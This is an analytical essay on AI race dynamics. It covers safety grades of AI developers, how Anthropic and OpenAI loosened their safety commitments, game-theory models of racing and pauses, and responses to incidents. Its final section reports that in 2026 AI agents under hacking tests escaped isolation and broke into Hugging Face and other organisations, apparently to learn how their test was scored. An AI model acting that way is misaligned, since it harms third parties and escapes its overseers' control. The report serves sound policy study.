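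The leaders also test their models more thoroughly before release, though with large gaps. None of the nine companies ran trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause serious harm, and almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing ended only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Testing this late is a weak safeguard against misalignment, because a misaligned model has its best chance to interfere with the training of its successors when it is running on the company's own systems.

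Low scores are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to take official reports as truthful. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey. Mistral objected that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. One indicator is whether a developer prevents users from training the safeguards out of its models, which Mistral can hardly do because it publishes models that anyone can download and change. But it could still test them for dangerous abilities or publish alignment research, so the objection does not explain its failing grades in those areas.

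### How the leaders loosened their own promises

A leader can also become less careful without losing its place. Anthropic's voluntary policy for handling catastrophic risks is the clearest case, because the company has published each version since 2023. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, whatever anyone else did.

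Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

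An appendix lists what Anthropic still promises about delays. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
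- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Lifland feared. The leading company changes so often that Anthropic might rarely have clear evidence that it is far enough ahead for the first promise to apply. But Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

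People disagree about how much this matters. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the change is massive because the old policy could have made its promise conditional on rivals' conduct but did not. One reviewer for the safety index thinks Anthropic's retreat has undermined such policies across the industry. In its defence, Anthropic (2026) said when it announced version 3.0 that the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and make it easier to hold the company to them. Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on its models' risks and have outsiders review the reports.

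The people at Anthropic may be as worried about misalignment as before, and may have concluded that stopping alone would do no good. But their concern affects a race only through what the company will give up for safety, and on paper Anthropic now promises to give up less. It can still do more than it promises, as it did when it decided to postpone a training run.

OpenAI had added a similar clause ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

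These conditions rule out OpenAI quietly lowering its standards to match the worst competitor. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more reckless, because once people can get dangerous help from one unprotected system, a second adds less danger. OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision, after hearing from an internal group of safety advisers.

The index's reviewers also judge that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have anything durable to replace it.

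Safety staff may matter as much as written rules, but outsiders have more trouble judging changes in staff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had at the end of July 2026 disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. The accounts differ on whether the original team still exists, and neither shows whether OpenAI now does less to assess catastrophic risks.

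Under the conditional clauses in these policies, a careless newcomer could do harm without overtaking the careful leaders. The usual objection to a later arrival assumes that the harm comes from overtaking. Anthropic's promise to use a lead for safety lapses if the newcomer comes close, and OpenAI may relax its safeguards if the newcomer releases a dangerous system without any. The policies could also raise standards, since Anthropic promises to match careful competitors, but that promise requires strong evidence about all of them. One careless or secretive developer with a highly capable model is enough to prevent it from applying.

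### Two readings of China

The grades are the first evidence for the pessimistic reading. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework, and all three failed in both risk assessment and existential safety. The reviewers found little sign that the companies engage with existential risk, and thought the grades they did earn largely reflected Chinese regulation. The Future of Life Institute describes leaving such risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

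A Chinese company that took the lead might also have little freedom to be careful. Until China can make enough advanced chips of its own, that company would have American rivals with far more compute just behind it. Even if it were seriously worried about alignment, it would have only weeks or months to spend on precautions. An American company with an equally narrow lead would face the same problem.

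The optimistic reading is that the Chinese state cares more about spreading useful AI through its economy than about reaching AGI first, that Chinese scientists share Western scientists' fears about AI, and that China is setting up institutions to address them. Both the concern and some research on it exist in China. Yi Zeng, one of the index's seven reviewers, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and directs a laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment" (superalignment means aligning AI that is more capable than people). He graded companies alongside Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

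That does not show how much influence such scientists have over developers. The state's priorities also do not determine what every company is trying to build. DeepSeek had no model among the ten best when the institute chose companies for its index, but the institute kept it in because the company was still investing in research towards superintelligence.

China's regulations are firmer evidence. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires. Companies must label AI-generated content and report incidents, and voluntary national standards describe how they should manage risks. On some indicators, this gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones. Incident reports could help reveal misaligned behaviour, but content labels don't prevent it. The rules show that Beijing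 is willing to regulate AI developers, but not that it fears losing control of AI.

China's international plans are just as ambiguous. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) describe China's ambition to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI. These institutions could give Chinese officials and scientists a place to work on safety with other countries, but they could also be mainly a way for China to gain influence. Having two competing sets of institutions might also make it harder to agree on a limit that binds both superpowers.

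The low grades describe companies, while most of the hopeful evidence concerns the state and scientists outside those companies. If Chinese developers leave catastrophic risk to the government, they will probably be about as careful as the government tells them to be. Their own lack of plans would then matter less than it would at an American company that writes its own rules. If Beijing came to fear misaligned AI, it could hold a leading Chinese developer to stricter limits than Anthropic now sets for itself, and the developer could not remove those limits by publishing a new version of its own policy. Without that pressure from Beijing, the companies would have few plans of their own to rely on.

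Chinese companies also differ among themselves. Reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, and with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. They found some safety research at Z.ai, which, unlike xAI, answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek. We therefore can't infer much about how careful the leader would be from a forecast that "China" will lead in 2045, even if today's companies were still in front.

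### Other possible successors

One of the other American companies, xAI, already led briefly in July 2025. The index's reviewers found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team, and it did not publish test results on its models' ability to do AI research. Its safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but no procedure connects them to decisions about releasing a model, so publishing the framework commits the company to very little.

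Meta, by contrast, rose from sixth place to fourth between the index's two latest editions, with a more detailed framework and more testing, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers noted that Meta had begun to engage with the risks of the most advanced AI, though it still failed in existential safety. Because these changes took about seven months, grades from 2026 are poor evidence of how companies will behave in 2035, and they do not cover companies that do not exist yet.

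A government or military project is harder to assess, because nobody grades governments in the same way. The American government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are mixed evidence. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract when it refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, within days of its release. NDTV reports that the administration lifted its ban on Anthropic at the end of the month.

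So the government pressed for fewer limits when it wanted to use AI itself, and for more when others might use it. Both disputes were about who may use AI and for what, so they are weak evidence of how either side would treat a system that might not obey anyone. Losing a contract is evidence that Anthropic acted on principle, but the principle concerns how AI is used rather than whether it is aligned.

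Armed forces have a reason to want weapons that follow orders, and a state project would not have to release products to earn money. But it would probably work in secret, so outsiders would lose most of the evidence they now use to judge developers. It might also draw on a leading company's models and staff, and so inherit some of its habits. The companies have moved closer to this kind of work, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversing earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

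Developers who build on an open-weight model could retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the original developer could not recall it or make them follow its safety policy. They would usually start from a model behind the frontier, so they would need a great deal of compute or a new idea to take the lead. They are more likely to complicate an agreement among the leading companies than to overtake them. If six companies promised to stay below some level of capability, a seventh group could still start from an open-weight model just below that level and continue past it.

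### Whether leading makes a company more careful

The three companies with the best safety grades have also spent long periods at or near the front in capability. One explanation is that unusually careful people happened to found or join the companies that succeeded, in which case their successors would have no particular reason to be careful. Another is that success itself makes companies more careful. A leader has more money for safety research, attracts more attention from governments, and sees dangerous behaviour in its own models before other companies see it in theirs. OpenAI began its expensive monitoring after seeing such behaviour. If so, a successor would become more careful as it approached the front, and its present grade would understate how careful it would be by then.

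The index provides some evidence about these explanations, but not enough to separate them. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F in the year after it briefly led. This is weak evidence against the idea that reaching the front is enough to make a company careful, because xAI's lead was narrow and lasted only weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so they may have done so because the law required it. Where the law requires precautions, even a successor unconcerned about alignment would have to take some of them.

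Companies' public statements are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence, especially when the companies are behind. A company can promise to stop at a dangerous capability without giving anything up while its models are far from having it. It may even gain from calling for a slowdown, if the limits would hold back the leader and let followers catch up. Silence is not conclusive either, because a company with weak models has less reason to publish plans for controlling very strong ones.

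Leaders can also make promises that require little sacrifice. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that their support depended on several well-funded companies in multiple countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies committed to stopping first. Such statements are useful if a joint agreement becomes possible, because they make it embarrassing to refuse, but they are much less useful as evidence of what a company would give up on its own.

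A developer shows how much it cares about alignment when it has a strong model, a rival close behind and a reason to wait. American companies have faced this situation several times, with mixed results, but Chinese companies have not yet faced it while in the lead.

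## What models and experiments say about how racers behave

No race to transformative AI has finished, and companies seldom reveal how much safety they would give up to stay ahead of a close rival. Researchers therefore study such races with game theory, working out what each racer would do if it chose its best response to the others. They have also begun to test the theory on volunteers who play for money. The researchers invented most of the numbers in their models, so the results can help show whether a longer race, a narrower lead or another rival makes cutting corners more attractive, but they are weaker evidence of how much.

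### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers still use as a starting point. Each team has a capability set by luck and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so taking every precaution lowers the score by one point. The team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that the AI turns out well, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

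A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 minus its enmity if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.6, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, its score is 0.1. The follower can match that score by cutting its own safety to 0.5, which gives it a 50% chance of success and an expected payoff of 0.5. If it holds back, it has an 80% chance of getting 0.5, for an expected payoff of only 0.4, so it races. But if the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the follower would have to cut its own to 0.3, and its expected payoff would be 0.3 whether it raced or held back. So 0.6 is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason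 to race.

In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the lead of 0.3 leaves a 40% chance of disaster. Either halving the lead or doubling the enmity raises that to 70%.

In this version of the race, the more capable team always wins, but a follower still makes the outcome more dangerous because the leader gives up safety to stay ahead. Anthropic's policy fits this pattern, since the company promises to delay only while it has a significant lead.

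Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
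|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Disclosure meant to build trust between rivals could therefore make the race more dangerous, because audits that show a rival is keeping its promises may also show how close it is. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of an agreement.

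More teams can make a race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than haste. Only weak teams take risks, and the leading team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 5 and enmity was 0.5, the chance of disaster would be 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model measures leads in points of capability, so it can't convert a lead of seven months into a level of safety. It also doesn't represent the passage of time, since each team makes a single choice and then one team wins.

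### Why a short race rewards unsafe play

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds rounds of development to the race. Companies must complete a certain number of rounds to reach a large final prize, and they earn ordinary profits from their products along the way. A safe company pays for safety precautions in every round and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one skips them and moves faster, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Customers may also find out that its product is unsafe and refuse to use it for that round.

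Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race lasts 100 rounds, and unsafe companies move one and a half times as fast. The prize is then worth 100 a round, far more than the 4 a round that companies share in the product market. Two safe companies finish together and get 50 a round each. An unsafe company racing a safe one finishes in two thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 a round to it. If unsafe development carries a 60% risk of a setback, its average falls to 60. Two unsafe companies share the prize and average 30 each.

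The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, getting 60 instead of 50 against a safe rival and 30 instead of nothing against an unsafe one. But if both are unsafe, each gets 30, when each could have had 50 if both had been safe.

More generally, if unsafe development is *s* times as fast, companies are better off all being safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is earning more, rather than reasoning this out. These players settle on safety only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 comes from adding up the prizes won against one safe and one unsafe rival. An unsafe company wins 1.5 prizes (one from the safe rival and half from the unsafe one), which is three times the half prize a safe company wins, all of it from the safe rival. With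 a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%, and any risk between them produces the dilemma.

If the race lasts a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so almost all the money is in the product market. Suppose safety costs 1 a round, customers detect unsafe development in one round out of ten, and the risk of a setback is still 60%. Two safe companies earn 1 a round each, while a company that turns unsafe against a safe rival can expect about 0.86. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company earns 0.84 and an unsafe one 0.79. Being safe now pays better in both cases, because unsafe development puts a good business at risk for a distant prize.

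This is the best theoretical support for thinking that a later arrival makes racers more careful, but the effect depends on how much they expect to win. If the prize were 10,000 times as large, racers in the million-round race would have the same incentives as those in the short one. A government that expects transformative AI to give it control of the world economy might see even a twenty-year race as short.

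Most of the strategies are also fixed for the whole race. Players either always play safe, always play unsafe, or start safe and then copy their rival's last move. None of them is careful for years and then rushes near the end, though one would expect that of a company that follows its incentives. A later arrival might therefore add careful years at the beginning without changing the last few.

Han and colleagues also find that companies in a long race can be too careful. If the risk of a setback is low, everyone may be better off with faster, less safe development, and they suggest encouraging it. But they measure welfare by the racers' own earnings. In the basic model a setback hurts only the company that caused it, and in an extension it also hurts the other racers. Neither version accounts for a disaster that would kill people outside the race. In the extension, companies in a long race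 take more risks, because each bears only part of the damage it causes. Losing control of a very capable AI would be a shared disaster of this kind, so the finding that companies are careful in a long race is less reassuring.

Adding companies makes the short race more dangerous because it raises the chance that at least one is unsafe and wins. In a large enough group, copying the most successful players may not lead to safety at any level of risk.

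### What volunteers did when they fell behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this model into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Players played in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round.

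The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner could lose everything earned in the game, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. For a winner who had always been unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who were always safe would get 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe would each expect about 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

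The volunteers still chose unsafe development most of the time. From the second round on, they did so in 64% of choices when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% at both 60% and 90%. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, or their prediction that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would influence how safely they played.

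They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rivals. If a player had just been safe, was about level with the rival, and would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time, that share would rise to about 65% after a round in which the rival was unsafe. In the kind of analysis the researchers had planned before the experiment, it would rise only to about 57%, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. That analysis allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, so part of the larger effect may come from differences between pairs.

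The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would do so about 57% of the time when one step behind. This result is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounts for how each person played the first round. Among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that averages over all these situations, players who were ahead made, if anything, slightly more unsafe choices.

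Position in the race is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because unsafe choices put a player in front. Winners had made unsafe choices more often than losers. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish causation, and they describe the findings about rivals and position as exploratory.

The players were also risking a few pounds of their own, whereas a careless AI developer would put other people in danger. Because everyone in the experiment had a competitor, it cannot show how much competition reduced safety. It gives some reason to think that carelessness spreads from one racer to another, even among people who are not especially fond of risk.

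### When a pause would be stable

A racer that can cut its precautions a little at a time is always tempted to cut them a little more. Governments might face a blunter choice between racing and stopping. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled that choice for two countries that want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing country wins, and pausing carries none. The model has four main quantities:

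- The capability gap is how far one country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, when the loser of a safe race benefits as much as the winner, to 1, when the loser gets nothing.
- Uncertainty determines how much the outcome depends on capability and effort rather than luck.
- The cost of catastrophe is how bad it would be for both countries, compared with the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.

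A pause is stable if neither country would gain by abandoning it while the other kept to it. Roussel and colleagues give formulas for how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a pause to be stable. The table applies these formulas to two countries that are exactly level in the race.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Cost above which a country pauses if its rival does | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
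|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both countries race if they consider catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above 8.9 they both pause. In between, either outcome is stable, and what happens depends on whether each trusts the other, as in the stag hunt that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described. (Dung is also one of the authors here.)

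A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to keep because the loser has less to fear. Greater uncertainty also helps because racing then adds less to a country's chance of winning. If one of two equal countries races while the other pauses, the racing country's chance rises from 50% to 82% when uncertainty is 0.1, but only to 68% when it is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one of the countries always wins, so the quantity behaves more like doubt about which country will win.

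A lead makes the leading country more willing to pause and the follower less willing. This example keeps the top row's assumptions, except that one country has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. That country pauses whatever its rival does, provided it thinks catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The follower pauses only if it puts that ratio above 3.6, even when the leader has paused. If both think catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower then has a 38% chance of winning, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6%, which is higher than if both pause but lower than the 15% if both race.

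Here, a follower that is far behind may keep going, because a leader that has stopped gives it a real chance of winning, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it gives up if it is far enough behind, so a long lead makes the whole race safe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising and that a pause may soon be in each country's interest. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. Polls and letters are weak evidence of how a head of government would weigh extinction against defeat. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Its model is also heavily simplified, with countries that choose once between only two options and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

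### How long a pause stays enforceable

A pause has to hold for months or years, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how that changes the incentive to cheat. In its scenario, two countries stop trying to make AI more capable but continue safety research. One is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips, and their total compute doubles every six months.

If the follower cheats while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. At the start, about 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, but later it has to rely on its own slower research.

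A follower that cheats later starts from the same position but has more chips, so it needs less time to catch up. The visible gap between the countries is the same, but the leader has less time to notice and respond.

| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Gan then calculates how likely discovery must be to deter cheating. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are back in an open race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because a 32% chance of 1 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average about 2.5, the same as cooperating.

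Deterrence does not need near-certain detection, but inspectors have less and less time to reach the required chance of detection. They have to look harder, which makes inspections more expensive. Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. With Gan's figures, inspections become too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the time the follower would need to catch up falls below 6.9 months.

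That date depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36, and if they cost twice as much, it can never start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. An agreement that also commits both countries to equal safety research lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

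Similar countries have less time for an agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and at Gan's price for inspections no agreement could begin. If two countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, so an agreement can last only if a small lead is not enough to win. If winning takes a 12-month lead, the agreement could hold until month 12.4, but if it takes only a six-month lead, the agreement could not start.

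An agreement is therefore easier to make while one side is clearly ahead, which supports the case for negotiating before China catches up. It is also easier to enforce early in a pause. Enforcement gets harder as a pause goes on, whenever it began, so this is no reason to start one sooner. It does suggest limiting chips as well as research. In Gan's equations, the time available for a response shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so it would not shrink if neither country could add compute.

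The dates have little support because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration. The model also counts a follower as the winner once it passes a paused leader, even though the leader in the same simulation restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only that stage matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

### What a later arrival would change

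The effect of delay differs between these models because a delay can change different things. Slow technical progress adds development rounds, which in the model of Han and colleagues makes ordinary business more important than the final prize. Slow progress also gives new companies time to join and followers time to catch up, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues both changes usually reduce the winner's safety. Neither model shows which effect is larger.

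A deliberate pause adds years but no rounds of development, so the companies resume as close to transformative AI as they were before. While everyone complies, the gaps between companies stay the same, so they need not narrow as they can when progress is slow. However, the time available to catch a company that breaks the pause shrinks.

A long delay of either kind could bring the United States and China level, as Forethought's researchers expected by 2045. In three of these models, equality makes caution harder: the winner has no lead to give up for safety, neither country will pause while the other races unless it greatly fears catastrophe, and a country that cheats needs little time to pull ahead. The main advantage of equality is that the follower is less desperate. With the figures used above, a follower with only a 12% chance of winning an even contest joins a pause if it rates the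 harm from catastrophe above 3.6, while an equal rival joins at 1.6.

A slowdown in one country can also raise the total risk if it comes late in the race. Gan simulates rules that bind only the leader, while the follower's safety research is half as productive. Without any rules, the chance of a catastrophe from either country is 80%. A monthly limit on risk lowers the risk from the leader's programme alone from 75% to 65% but raises the total to 97%. This limit slows the leader most near the end, when its AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up with AI that is just as capable and less safe. A steady limit that leaves 5% of compute for capabilities research and gives 25% to safety lowers the total to 41%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower continues to the end, the risk is 86% even with the steady limit.

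### One racer without concern

In the simple models, every racer is equally concerned about disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a payoff of 0 if a disaster happens. Roussel and colleagues assign both countries the same loss from a disaster and leave differing beliefs to later work. None of the five papers analyzes a racer that sees no danger at all, but the consequences follow from the models' rules.

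In the earlier example, the two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5. An unconcerned follower will drop every precaution to win, so the leader can stay ahead only by lowering its safety to 0.3. This raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%. A careful follower with the maximum enmity of 1 would have the same effect, so the follower's lack of concern would make no difference if the teams' enmity were already 1.

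An unconcerned leader does more damage because it has no reason to keep any precaution that slows it down, and the careful follower cannot overtake it even by dropping all its own precautions. The table compares the two cases in this model and in the model of a pause, using a winner's advantage of 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a loss from catastrophe of 5 for any country that is concerned.

| Chance of disaster | Both concerned | Follower unconcerned | Leader unconcerned |
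|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, lead of 0.3 | 40% | 70% | Up to 100% |
| Two teams, lead of 0.6 | 0% | 40% | Up to 100% |
| Two countries, one clearly ahead | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| Two countries, level | 0% or 15% | 15% | 15% |

A careful leader can protect itself against a careless follower if its lead is long enough. With a lead of a full point, it could take every precaution and still win. If the leader is careless, no lead helps, however long, and a longer one makes it harder for anyone else to get there first. When the racers are level, it hardly matters which one is careless, because the other will race as well. Similarly, in Grace's game, a worried player builds because its rival is certain to.

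Race length also affects whether recklessness spreads. In the short race of Han and colleagues, if the risk of a setback is 90%, two careful companies would stay safe, but a careful company facing a reckless one would do better to copy it, since it gets nothing by coming second. In the long race with a 60% risk, the careful company earns slightly more by staying safe, whatever its rival does. A later arrival could therefore stop one company's recklessness from spreading, which would make the years before transformative AI safer. But the reckless company is still faster, so it would build transformative AI first and win the final prize unless something stopped it. In reality, a company that took such risks for years might well fail on the way and leave the prize to a careful rival, but the model gives the safe company no share of the prize even then.

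One unconcerned party on either side can make an agreement fail. If a country in Gan's example believed that catastrophe was impossible, its only gain from a pause would be the 0.6 it saves in development costs, and it would be much more tempted to cheat. If inspections cost the same, deterring it would take a response time of about 54 months, but only 12 are available. It might still sign if inspections cost less than a quarter as much.

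Great concern about catastrophe can also make the agreement harder to enforce. The agreement depends on the threat to restart if a rival cheats, but a government that considers a race almost certain to end in disaster would rather lose than carry out that threat. When Gan uses the simulation's estimate that a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, no amount of inspection deters cheating at the start of the pause. The threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety research has made a race more survivable. By then, only about four months remain before the shrinking response time makes inspections too expensive.

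## Whether warning shots lead rivals to coordinate

In most models of an AI race, whether a pause can hold depends on how much the racers fear a catastrophe. A warning shot could make them fear it more, which is why Lifland thought in 2022 that a later arrival might help slightly. An early test came in 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack. By early December, companies and governments had had almost five months to respond.

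### The break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

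Other companies had similar failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April, and Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. OpenAI then reviewed what its agents had been doing and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

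The table lists the main responses. None of them is legally binding.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Unilateral or shared | Did the break-ins cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from AI company employees | 28 July | Shared, but only a request | Probably not |
| OpenAI's training pauses | August and September | Unilateral | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause of some tests and training | August | Unilateral | Very probably |
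| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Unilateral | Indirectly |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 25 September | Shared by two governments | Partly |
| White House accord | 29 September | Shared by six companies | Partly |

### What employees and companies did

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, and Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

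The letter came out 12 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but its signatories gave a different reason for writing it. They feared that companies were close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control AI. Collecting so many signatures from rival companies probably took more than 12 days. The attack may have drawn more attention to the letter without having prompted it.

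John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, meaning that people know their rivals are worried too, and know that their rivals know it. This could change the outcome of a stag hunt, since each side holds back only if it expects the other to. OpenAI also endorsed the aim as a company, as thezvi records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but put the need for pacing at "some point in the future".

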